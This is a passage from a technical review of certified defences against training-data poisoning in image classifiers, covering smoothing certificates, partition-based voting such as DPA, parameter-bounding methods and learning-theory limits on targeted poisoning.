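The CIFAR-10 training set can be treated as a single point with 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, coordinates. Adding noise turns the point into a cloud, and poisoning moves the centre of the cloud by some distance $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap so much that training on samples from either must give similar results. At worst, the share of models that give the original label falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.2 would leave at least 68% of models in agreement, and the worst-case share would not fall to one half until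 the shift reached 0.32. The bound also holds when starting from the poisoned data, which is all the defender has, because the distance between the poisoned and clean sets is the same in both directions.

The argument puts no conditions on what happens after the noise is added, so the developer can use any denoiser and any training method, as long as the suspect data does not reach the model by another route. In one variant, Hong and colleagues train the model for ten passes on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to denoised ones. They say the guarantee still holds, but that does not follow from this argument, because the first ten passes use any poisoned images without noise. Starting from a model pre-trained on separate data avoids the problem.

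The other obstacle is computing time. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models for their certificates. With a fast recipe, training took 15 seconds per model and 1.7 days in total on one graphics card. The models in their attack tests took 30 minutes each to train, and at that rate 10,000 would take about seven months.

### How far the certificate reaches

A gradient-matching attack lies far outside the radius. If an attacker changes every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255, the image moves by a Euclidean distance of

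$$\sqrt{3{,}072}\times\frac{16}{255}\approx 3.5 .$$

Squared distances add up across images, so 500 such images move the training set by $\sqrt{500}\times3.48$, or about 78. This figure uses colour values from 0 to 1, the scale on which Hong and colleagues measure attacks. But they define the noise on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so the figure to compare with the radius is about 156.

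In the best possible case, all 10,000 models agree. At 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is then 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2 times $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 0.25, the radius is 0.8, almost 200 times too small. Even if the noise were on the 0-to-1 scale, the radius would be almost 100 times too small. Real poisons need not use the full bound at every pixel, but smaller perturbations are unlikely to close a gap this large.

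A radius of 0.8 would cover a change of just under two colour levels to every value in a single image. Spread over 500 images, the same radius allows a change of one level in about 20 of each image's 3,072 values. Hong and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering changes of 2 levels, compared with the attacks' 16, which fits the calculation for one poisoned image but not for 500.

Their definition of distance is also ambiguous. They describe it as the sum of the perturbations across all images, which would be about 1,740 on the 0-to-1 scale for the attack above. The smoothing argument supports the root of the summed squares, which is 78. Because the plain sum is never smaller than this root, a certificate for the root is also valid for the sum. The wording therefore doesn't undermine the guarantee, but it makes the attack look even further outside the certified range.

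Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, had already worked out a smoothing certificate for backdoors and stated the distance precisely. If $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$ and $p_B$ is an upper estimate of the vote share of the second most common label, the prediction is safe when

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}\;<\;\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

This radius equals the earlier one when $p_B=1-p_A$. If an attacker puts the same pattern on $m$ images, the largest pattern the certificate covers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it is a tenth as large for 100 poisons as for one.

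Weber and colleagues did not denoise the images, so their models would have been trained on noisy images but tested on clean ones. They therefore added noise to the test image too, using noise that was fixed for each model and computed from its parameters. On a ten-class part of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

In their small CIFAR-10 experiment, they fine-tuned 1,000 models on 50 images (0.1% of the training set), with noise of 0.2. The triggers had a Euclidean norm of 0.1, which is less than half a colour level per value if spread evenly over the whole image. Certified accuracy was about 24% on the test images where the backdoor fooled an undefended model. Even with unanimous votes, the certified radius would be about 0.5, enough to cover at most two dozen training images with such a trigger.

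*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) measures an attack by the number of pixels and labels changed instead of by distance. Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using 100 training images. They could certify 36% of test images against an attacker who changed any two pixels or labels.

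More careful algebra would not enlarge these radii, because Weber and colleagues proved that their condition is the best possible if the defender knows only the vote shares. For any change that violates it, some training procedure would produce the same votes and still let the attack succeed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge an "extremely large gap" between what they can certify and what current attacks achieve. To narrow that gap by certifying larger changes at the same noise level and vote share, a proof would have to use some further fact about how the models learn.

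## What can be guaranteed about a trained model?

Existing certificates can protect a CIFAR-10 prediction against any change to a few training images, far fewer than the 500 altered in a typical gradient-matching attack. Smoothing certificates, such as the one for denoising, hold only if the total size of the changes stays within a limit. Voting methods limit how many models a poisoned example can reach, so their guarantees hold however much each example is changed. Newer methods use a single, nearly ordinary training run and calculate how far poisoning could have moved each model parameter.

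### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard voting method, known as DPA. The developer:

1. computes a whole number from each training example by a fixed rule, called a hash function (for images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values);
2. divides that number by $k$ and uses the remainder to assign the example to one of $k$ groups;
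3. trains a separate model on each group, with the examples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed;
4. has every model classify the test image and takes the most common label, settling ties in favour of the class with the lower number.

An example's group depends only on the example itself. If an attacker inserts or deletes one example, the others stay in their groups, so only one group changes. The other $k-1$ models train on the same data in the same order from the same seed, so they are identical to before and vote the same way. The model for the changed group could change in any way, but it has only one vote. At worst, that vote switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two.

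Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction cannot change as long as the total number of insertions and deletions is at most

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ mean rounding down.

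Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 130 votes for "airplane", 80 for "frog" and 40 for other classes. If 25 votes switch from "airplane" to "frog", both classes have 105. Ties go to the class with the lower number, and CIFAR-10 numbers airplanes 0 and frogs 6, so "airplane" still wins and the certificate is 25. With the opposite numbering, "frog" would win the tie and the certificate would be 24. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image can have a different hash and be assigned to a different group. Either certificate therefore covers 12 altered images.

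The proof assumes nothing about what the poisons look like, so it covers clean-label attacks, mislabelled images and future attack methods. It also applies to each test image separately, which a defence against targeted poisoning needs.

The defender can calculate the certificate from the suspect data. If the clean dataset differs from the suspect data by at most $\rho$ insertions and deletions, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

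### More models, weaker models

Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only $k$, so no certificate can exceed half the number of models. But with more models, each one has fewer examples to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, MNIST (60,000 small training images of handwritten digits) and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The second-last column gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images had a correct and certified prediction. The times are for one graphics card, although the models can train in parallel.

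| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
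| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. A vote among 3,000 such models was 93% accurate, though each model was right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, the best certificate covered nine changes, or four altered images, and the vote was 70% accurate, compared with 92–95% for the undefended models in earlier tests.

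A 1% attack on CIFAR-10 alters 500 images, so the attacker could put ten in each of 50 groups and influence every model. To certify a prediction against 500 altered images, which count as 1,000 changes, a developer would need at least 2,000 models in complete agreement. With 2,000 models, each would have to learn ten classes from 25 images.

Levine and Feizi obtained much larger certificates against attackers who can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every model can use features learned from all of them and take only the labels from its own group. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models had an accuracy of 89.0% and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels. This guarantee does not cover clean-label attacks, which could corrupt the shared features.

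### Getting more from the votes

Bagging is an older technique that other researchers adapted to poisoning at about the same time. It trains each model on an independent random sample of the data. A poisoned example may then appear in several samples or in none, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that bagging's certificates were smaller than DPA's for the typical test image on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

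*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which lets the models' training sets overlap in a fixed pattern. The developer splits the data into $kd$ buckets, trains $kd$ models and sends each bucket to $d$ of them. Each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, and each example still reaches $1/k$ of the models. But an attacker can no longer target the models voting for the winning class one at a time, because each poisoned example affects a fixed set of $d$ models, some of which may already be voting for the runner-up.

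With $k=50$ and $d=16$, for example, there are 800 models and each example reaches 16 of them. If all 16 vote for the winner, one poison can cut the lead by 32, so overturning a lead of 320 takes at least ten poisons. If only 12 vote for the winner and the other four already vote for the runner-up, one poison can cut the lead by 24. If no bucket allows a larger cut, overturning the same lead takes at least 14 poisons. In the paper's tests, the method raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, but it requires training $d$ times as many models.

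*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes an improvement that takes less computation. DPA counts only each model's top class. *Run-Off Election* adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. In the example with 250 models, suppose that of the 40 models that voted for other classes, 30 score "airplane" above "frog" and 10 do the reverse. The second round is then 160 to 90, and the certificate rises from 25 changes to 35, or 17 altered images.

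The certificate must also cover other attacks on a two-round election. An attacker could eliminate "airplane" in the first round by lifting two classes above it, or replace "frog" with an opponent that is easier to promote in the second. If the 40 votes are five for each of the other eight classes, the first attack takes at least 63 changes and the second at least 38. Beating "airplane" directly takes 36, so the certificate is 35.

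Rezaei and colleagues also tested a "boosted" version of DPA, which trains $d$ models on each group from different random seeds and averages their scores. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 groups, or $k=50$ for Finite Aggregation. Each altered image counts as two changes.

| Method | Models trained | Certified accuracy, 10 changes | Certified accuracy, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
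| DPA | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 800 | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 1,600 | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The run-off requires no extra training. With 250 groups, training took about three hours for DPA with a run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d=16$. Rezaei and colleagues found that the run-off can slightly lower clean accuracy, because it counts votes from models that have little information about the image.

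The last row of the table may be unreliable. Doubling the number of boosted models from 800 to 1,600 raised certified accuracy at 20 changes by 20 points on CIFAR-10, but by less than half a point on traffic signs. Averaging over more random seeds is unlikely to explain such a difference, and the larger CIFAR-10 ensemble may have used a different training recipe. Half of the test images have a certificate for nine altered images if the row is right, and for about five if it is excluded.

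Training the individual models better can help as much as improving how their votes are combined. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs by changing only the data augmentation, with no loss of accuracy. They also conjecture that voting is a nearly optimal defence if the models learn from as few examples as possible.

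Voting also doesn't have to be slow to train. Since the computation in most networks grows with the square of their width, Wang and Feizi divided the width of each model by the square root of the number of models. On ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours to train, while one wide model took 5.3 hours. The narrow models took longer to classify 50,000 images, at 78–119 seconds instead of about 14. But 16 models can certify a prediction against at most eight changes, or four altered images, and Geiping and colleagues' attack on ImageNet altered roughly 640.

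Recent work has not closed this gap. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (April 2026) still describes voting over separate groups as the state of the art against general poisoning. DPA is also one of the baselines in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), which certifies models adapted to a new task from a few examples.

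Voting can guarantee almost nothing when data is scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks that learn from linked items, such as papers that cite one another. When an attacker could poison both labels and links, the smaller datasets could support only about ten groups, which left hardly any certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

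### How many poisons does it take to change one vote?

DPA's proof assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote, which is pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation, but only for attackers who flip labels.

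For each model and each class, they find the smallest number of flipped labels that would switch the model's vote to that class. They then find the fewest flips, across all the models, that would change the overall result. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the winner would also win a tie. An attacker has to switch three votes, so DPA certifies two flips. If each of the winner's models needs at least 20 flips to switch, the attacker needs at least 60, and the certificate rises to 59.

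Finding those numbers is hard for ordinary networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a mathematical idealisation, networks of infinite width. In one version with two classes, the prediction for a test image $t$ is simply the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,Q_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$, either 1 or −1, and $Q_i$ measures how similarly the network responds to that image and to $t$. The attacker's best plan is to flip the labels with the largest contributions first. If four images contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2, the sum is 7. Flipping the first label changes its contribution from 5 to −5 and the sum to −3, so one flip is enough.

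On CIFAR-10, another version of the method certified a median of 219 label flips with ten groups and 173 with 1,000 groups, using the same kind of model. On MNIST, it certified 356 flips with 12 groups but only 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data into many groups can therefore weaken the guarantee for a model that was already hard to poison. Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, with a single model.

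The median of 219 is lower than the 392 flips Levine and Feizi reached in 2020 with 1,000 linear classifiers that shared one set of learned features. Their median also covered all test images instead of only the correctly classified ones. The newer certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Real networks approach that limit as they get wider, but their guarantee is approximate.

### Bounding every parameter

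*Abstract Gradient Training* needs no ensemble. It follows one training run and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, chosen so that no allowed poisoning could push the parameter outside them. At the start the two limits are equal, because the attacker cannot influence the initial parameters. At each step, the method:

1. calculates the range of outputs that the network could give for each training example, allowing for every set of parameters within the current limits;
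2. works backwards through the network to find the range of each example's gradient;
3. combines these ranges into limits on the average gradient, assuming the attacker's worst choice of poisons;
4. updates both limits for every parameter.

If an attacker can replace up to $n$ examples in a batch of $b$ with anything at all, the gradient could be arbitrarily large. The developer therefore has to clip each entry of every gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The upper limit on the average gradient for one parameter is then

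$$\frac{1}{b}\Big(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest upper limits}\;+\;n\kappa\Big),$$

and the lower limit follows the same pattern with the signs reversed. Suppose the gradients for a parameter are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in a batch of four, $\kappa$ is 1, and the attacker can replace one example. Replacing the −0.1 with 1 raises the average from 0.15 to 0.425, and replacing the 0.4 with −1 lowers it to −0.2. If the parameter starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, it ends the step somewhere between 0.9575 and 1.02.

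For clean-label attacks, the developer can use the perturbation bound instead of clipping. The method calculates how much each image's gradient could change if its pixels changed within the bound, then adds up the $n$ largest changes. Its advantage over voting is that it takes the size of the perturbation into account, whereas voting gives the same certificate whether the attacker changes a pixel slightly or replaces the whole image.

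After training, the developer calculates the range of scores each class could receive on a test image if the parameters took any values within their final limits. If the predicted class's lowest score is at least as high as every other class's highest score, no allowed poisoning could have changed the prediction. The guarantee holds for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data, both of which the attacker may know but can't change.

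### Why the limits drift apart

The calculation has to be cautious at every step, and the caution accumulates. Consider a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $(\theta-x)^2/2$. The gradient is $\theta-x$, so a step with learning rate 0.1 gives

$$\theta-0.1(\theta-x)=0.9\,\theta+0.1\,x .$$

Each training step shrinks the range of possible parameter values by a tenth. But the interval calculation treats the $\theta$ being updated and the $\theta$ in the gradient as if they could differ. It combines the highest possible parameter with the lowest possible gradient, so the calculated range grows by a tenth at each step. Starting from a width of 0.01, the calculated range is about 1.17 wide after 50 steps, even with no further poisoning, while the true range is about 0.00005 wide.

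The method also picks the worst poisons separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. It lets the attacker use the whole budget again in every batch. *Abstract Gradient Training* reports that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. Interval arithmetic also handles the standard loss for tasks with several classes poorly, which makes the bounds worse. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the bounds could become useless after a few training iterations.

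The successful tests therefore involve small models or short training runs:

- On household electricity data, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons kept a meaningful limit on its error even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 examples in a batch within a fixed bound.
- On MNIST, with the images compressed to 32 numbers each, the method certified a classifier against flipped labels in a few seconds. The paper puts the time for a DPA ensemble of 3,000 models at about 20 hours, but DPA's guarantees were stronger throughout. (Levine and Feizi's own timings imply about eight hours, not counting the time to learn the shared features.)
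- In a driving task, the researchers retrained only the final fully connected layers of a network that predicts steering angles. The limit on its error loosened as the number of possibly poisoned labels rose.

A test on retinal scans came closest to a clean-label attack. The researchers trained a small network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, using a method that made it resistant to small changes in its inputs. They then retrained only the last layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of them showing a condition the network had not seen. The attacker could perturb images from the half showing the new condition.

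Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could alter about 500 images per batch by more than 0.02 per pixel, or about five of the usual 255 colour levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Up to that point, the developer could be sure that retraining on the suspect images would not make the network less accurate on the test set.

These numbers are close to the 500 images and eight colour levels of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, but the task is much easier to certify because it has two classes and a trusted network, and only one layer trains. Gradient matching targets networks in which every layer trains from random parameters over tens of thousands of steps, and limits of this kind would become useless long before such training ended.

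### Exact answers for very small models

A certification method is sound if all its guarantees are true, and complete if it finds every true guarantee. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, so a failure to certify a prediction may mean only that the bounds are loose.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) developed the first certification method that is both sound and complete for models trained by gradient descent. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Some of its variables, such as parameters and pixel values, are ordinary numbers, while others, such as whether the attacker has altered a particular example, can only be 0 or 1.

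A standard solver then bounds the worst-case damage from above and below. Each solution it finds is a working attack, which shows that at least that much damage is possible. The solver also proves an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When the two bounds meet, the developer knows the worst attack exactly. If time runs out first, the proven limit is still a valid certificate.

An exact formulation can bound a trained model's parameters much more tightly than interval arithmetic. *Abstract Gradient Training* compares the two on a model with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, one of which could have a flipped label. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave parameter ranges with a total width of 339.7. The exact formulation reduced the total width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

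Sosnin and colleagues tested their method on models with a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, two species | 80 | 4 | replace any 8 examples |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | 10 | change 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 100 | 9 | flip labels |

On the half-moons dataset, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for five flipped labels or fewer. The number of possible attacks rises steeply, from about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 to 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For more flips, the method still gave valid certificates. Earlier incomplete methods certified nothing in these tests, because each poisoned example has so much influence in such a small dataset.

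In the diabetes test, the attacker tried to keep the training loss as high as possible. The most damaging choice of 50 altered values made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

Exact certification of a CIFAR-10 classifier is infeasible because it needs roughly one yes-or-no variable for every combination of neuron, training example in the batch and training step. A network with a single layer of 50 neurons would need about 500 million variables for the benchmark's 78,000 steps and batches of 128 images. Sosnin and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to study optimal attacks and find where the faster methods lose precision.

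Parameter bounds could still be useful inside a voting ensemble, where each model has less data and the bounds only have to show that changing a model's vote takes more than one poisoned example. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with networks of ordinary width, and the certificates improved when the number of groups was small or moderate. They considered only flipped labels. For clean-label attacks, a developer would need equally useful bounds on how many altered images would change each model's vote.

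## What limits does learning theory set on any defence?

In the worst case, an attacker who controls a fixed share of the training data can always get some inputs misclassified, whatever the defence and however much data the developer collects. Theorists have derived formulas for how the share of vulnerable inputs depends on the fraction of poisoned examples and on the VC dimension of the classifiers the developer considers. These formulas are informative for simple classifiers when very little of the data is poisoned, but useless for large networks.

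### The game

Theorists treat targeted poisoning as a game between an attacker and a learner, meaning any procedure that turns training data into a classifier. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of examples, each with one of two labels.
2. A training set of $n$ examples and one target example come independently from that distribution.
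3. The attacker studies the training set and the target, then replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples with anything at all.
4. The learner trains on the result, without knowing the target, and then classifies it.

The attacker wins if the learner gives the target the wrong label. Both sides have unlimited computing power, and the attacker may use false labels. Because the target is a random input, the attacker's chance of winning equals the average share of vulnerable inputs. An error of 10% under attack means the attacker could have succeeded against one input in ten.

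In the realisable version of the game, some rule in the class the learner considers, such as all straight-line boundaries, classifies every example correctly. In the agnostic version, there may be no such rule, because the labels are noisy or the class is too simple. Theorists then measure the excess error, which is the learner's error under attack minus the error of the best rule in the class.

### Budgets that shrink and budgets that don't

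In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody proved that any learnable class stays learnable in the realisable case if the number of poisons $b$ grows more slowly than the number of examples $n$. The learner can train on a random subset of $\sqrt{n/b}$ examples, which contains a poison with probability at most $\sqrt{b/n}$. With a million examples and 100 poisons, it would train on 100 examples and have at most a 1% chance of including a poison.

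This fails if the attacker can predict the subset. In that case, the learner can split the data into about $\sqrt{bn}$ groups, here 10,000 groups of 100, train a model on each group, and let the models vote. At most 1% of the groups contain poisoned examples, and the votes also provide certificates.

An attacker who can poison a fixed fraction of the data is much more dangerous. Gao and colleagues show this with data on two circles in three-dimensional space, an upper one with positive labels and a lower one with negative labels. A level plane between them classifies everything correctly. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the poisoned data perfectly and misclassifies the target.

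The learner can't rule out the tilted plane, because the labels on those arcs would be genuine if that plane were the true boundary. Any learner that can reach an error well below $\eta$ on clean data must be able to learn such small patterns. Given enough data, the attacker can therefore make such a learner misclassify almost any target, however small the fixed fraction is.

A learner can defend itself by ignoring patterns that rest on so few examples. Its error on clean data then no longer falls to zero, but most inputs become safe. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues found the best achievable trade-off in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. For a class of VC dimension $d$ in the realisable case, the lowest error a learner can guarantee under attack is of order $d\eta$. With $d=10$ and $\eta=1\%$, that is 0.1, ignoring constants.

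### Where the formula $d\eta$ comes from

The learner that achieves this rate also takes a majority vote, using models trained on $7\eta n$ separate groups of about $1/(7\eta)$ examples each. An attacker with $\eta n$ poisons can affect at most one group in seven. The majority can therefore be wrong about the target only if at least $1/2-1/7=5/14$ of the models would get it wrong without any poison. If the models' average error without poison is $e$, at most a fraction $14e/5$ of inputs can have that many wrong models.

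The best learners have an average error $e$ of at most about $d/m$ after $m$ clean examples. With $m = 1/(7\eta)$, $e$ is about $7d\eta$ and the vulnerable share is at most about $20d\eta$. Smaller groups would make the models less accurate, and larger ones would let the attacker reach a bigger share of the votes.

No learner can do much better, because an attacker can remove the evidence about rare inputs. Suppose a class of rules can label ten inputs in every possible way. Nine of the inputs each make up just under 1% of the data, and the tenth makes up the rest. If the target is one of the rare nine, an attacker who can change 1% of the training data can usually replace every copy of the target with correctly labelled copies of the common input. The learner then has no evidence about the target's label and can only guess. The rare inputs make up about 9% of the data, so the attacker can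 force an error of about 4.5%.

The constants matter a great deal. With $d=10$ and $\eta=1\%$, the voting learner would train each model on 14 examples, and the limit of $20d\eta$ would be 200%, which guarantees nothing. With the same $d$ and five poisons in 50,000 examples, the limit is 2%. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and the lower bound in their general theorem never exceeds 1%.

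A vote among linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. Hanneke and colleagues could guarantee only an error of order $d^3\eta$ for developers who need a single linear classifier in $d$ dimensions. They left open whether a better rate is possible.

### The poisoned coin

Noisy labels make the problem harder, as a simple example shows. Suppose there is only one possible input, and its label is the result of tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The learner sees $n$ tosses and has to predict one more. The best prediction is the more likely side, which is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. The attacker sees the target toss before altering up to a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ tosses the learner sees.

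The learner's obvious strategy is to predict whichever side came up more often. Suppose the coin is fair and the attacker can alter 100 of 10,000 tosses. About 95% of the time, the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can produce whichever majority makes the prediction wrong. Overall, the learner is wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack.

Every deterministic learner has a similar weakness. It predicts heads for a coin that almost always lands heads and tails for one that almost never does, so for some coin in between it is equally likely to predict either. For that coin, nearly every training set is within roughly $\sqrt{n}$ changes of one that reverses the prediction. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule. Chornomaz and colleagues describe the result as an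 error close to 1, which is equivalent for a nearly fair coin because the best rule is wrong about half the time.

The learner can avoid much of the problem by picking 100 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicting the majority among those. On average, only one of the 100 is poisoned, while the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about five. The attacker can therefore raise the error only from 50% to about 58%.

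Chornomaz and colleagues show with a simple argument that no learner can avoid some loss of this kind. Let $F(p)$ be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses of a coin with bias $p$. A learner that does well without an attack must have $F$ close to 0 when $p$ is clearly below one half and close to 1 when $p$ is clearly above it. With $\eta=1\%$, take 0.4 as clearly below and 0.6 as clearly above, and divide the range between them into ten steps of 0.02. Since $F$ rises by almost 1 in total, it must rise by about 0.1 or more in at least one step.

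The attacker picks the coin in the middle of that step, then alters 1% of the training tosses so that they look like tosses of the coin at the lower end of the step if the target toss is heads, or at the upper end if it is tails. The excess error is then at least about four percentage points. For a general budget $\eta$, a range of width $2\sqrt{\eta}$ contains $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ steps of width $2\eta$, so the excess error is of order $\sqrt{\eta}$.

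A class of VC dimension $d$ can behave like $d$ separate coins. Each coin supplies about $1/d$ of the training data, and the attacker can spend the whole budget on the coin that matters, altering a fraction $d\eta$ of its tosses. Chornomaz and colleagues draw the biases at random so that the other coins give the learner no clue about this one. The optimal excess error is therefore

$$\tilde\Theta\big(\min\{\sqrt{d\eta},\,1\}\big),$$

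where the symbol $\tilde\Theta$ means that the formula ignores constants and logarithmic factors. For $d=10$ and $\eta=1\%$, the square root is about 0.32, compared with 0.1 in the realisable case.

More data would not lower this figure. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at infinitely many sample sizes.

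### How a randomised learner reaches the limit

The learner that matches this rate uses a technique from differential privacy. Given a finite list of $M$ rules, it picks each rule $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is the rule's error on the training data and $t=\sqrt{\ln M/\eta}$. More accurate rules are more likely to be picked, but the attacker can't change the probabilities much.

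Suppose there are 1,000 rules and $\eta$ is 0.01%, so $t$ is about 263. Poisoning can change any rule's training error by at most 0.01 percentage points, which changes its probability of selection by at most about 5%. However, the chosen rule's training error is, on average, up to 2.6 percentage points higher than the best rule's. For infinite classes, the learner first chooses a finite list of representative rules, using a random sample small enough that it probably contains no poisons.

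The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers. Suppose the learner would call the target an airplane with probability 0.90 on the clean data, and the attacker can lower this to 0.85. The learner draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and answers "airplane" if $r$ is below the relevant probability. An attacker who knows $r$ can change the answer only if $r$ falls between 0.85 and 0.90. The learner's chance of error is 15% whether or not the attacker sees $r$. The guarantee holds because the attacker must fix the distribution of the data before the learner draws $r$.

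### Why the formulas do not reach large networks

Even for $d=10$ and $\eta=1\%$, the proven limits in the agnostic case are far apart. Chornomaz and colleagues show that the optimal excess error lies between

$$\frac{\sqrt{d\eta}}{36}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\ln\frac{e}{d\eta}.$$

The lower limit is 0.9 percentage points, but the upper limit is about 3,800%, so it rules nothing out. The upper limit falls below 100% only when $d\eta$ is less than about four millionths, which for $d=10$ means fewer than one poisoned example in 2.5 million.

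Common neural-network image classifiers can fit any labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so their VC dimension is at least 50,000. A 1% poisoning budget therefore gives $d\eta\ge 500$, and even a single poisoned image brings $d\eta$ to at least 1. At these values the upper bounds guarantee nothing. The lower bounds show only that some data distribution would be hopeless to defend, and CIFAR-10's images may be nothing like it.

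Training also favours some of the rules a network could represent over others, and VC dimension doesn't account for this. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler ones. This agrees with the direction of the formulas, but they can't predict how vulnerable a given network is.

### What correct labels change

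The attacker in the game above may use false labels. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) let the attacker add any number of examples, but every label must be correct and the attacker can't alter or remove the clean examples. They consider only the realisable case, in which some rule in the class is right, because otherwise it is unclear what a correct label would be.

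When the poisons are correctly labelled, a learner that chooses a rule consistent with all its training data keeps its overall error near $d/n$, because it must still fit the original clean examples. The attacker can only choose where the errors fall, but can choose again for each target. The relevant measure is therefore the attackable rate, the share of inputs that some set of correctly labelled poisons would cause the learner to misclassify.

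Blum and colleagues illustrate the difference with intervals. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a rule labels one interval positive and everything else negative. In truth every number is negative, and the training set contains 99 negative examples that divide the line into 100 equal gaps. Two learners both fit this data:

- A cautious learner chooses the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples. There are none, so it labels everything negative and makes no errors.
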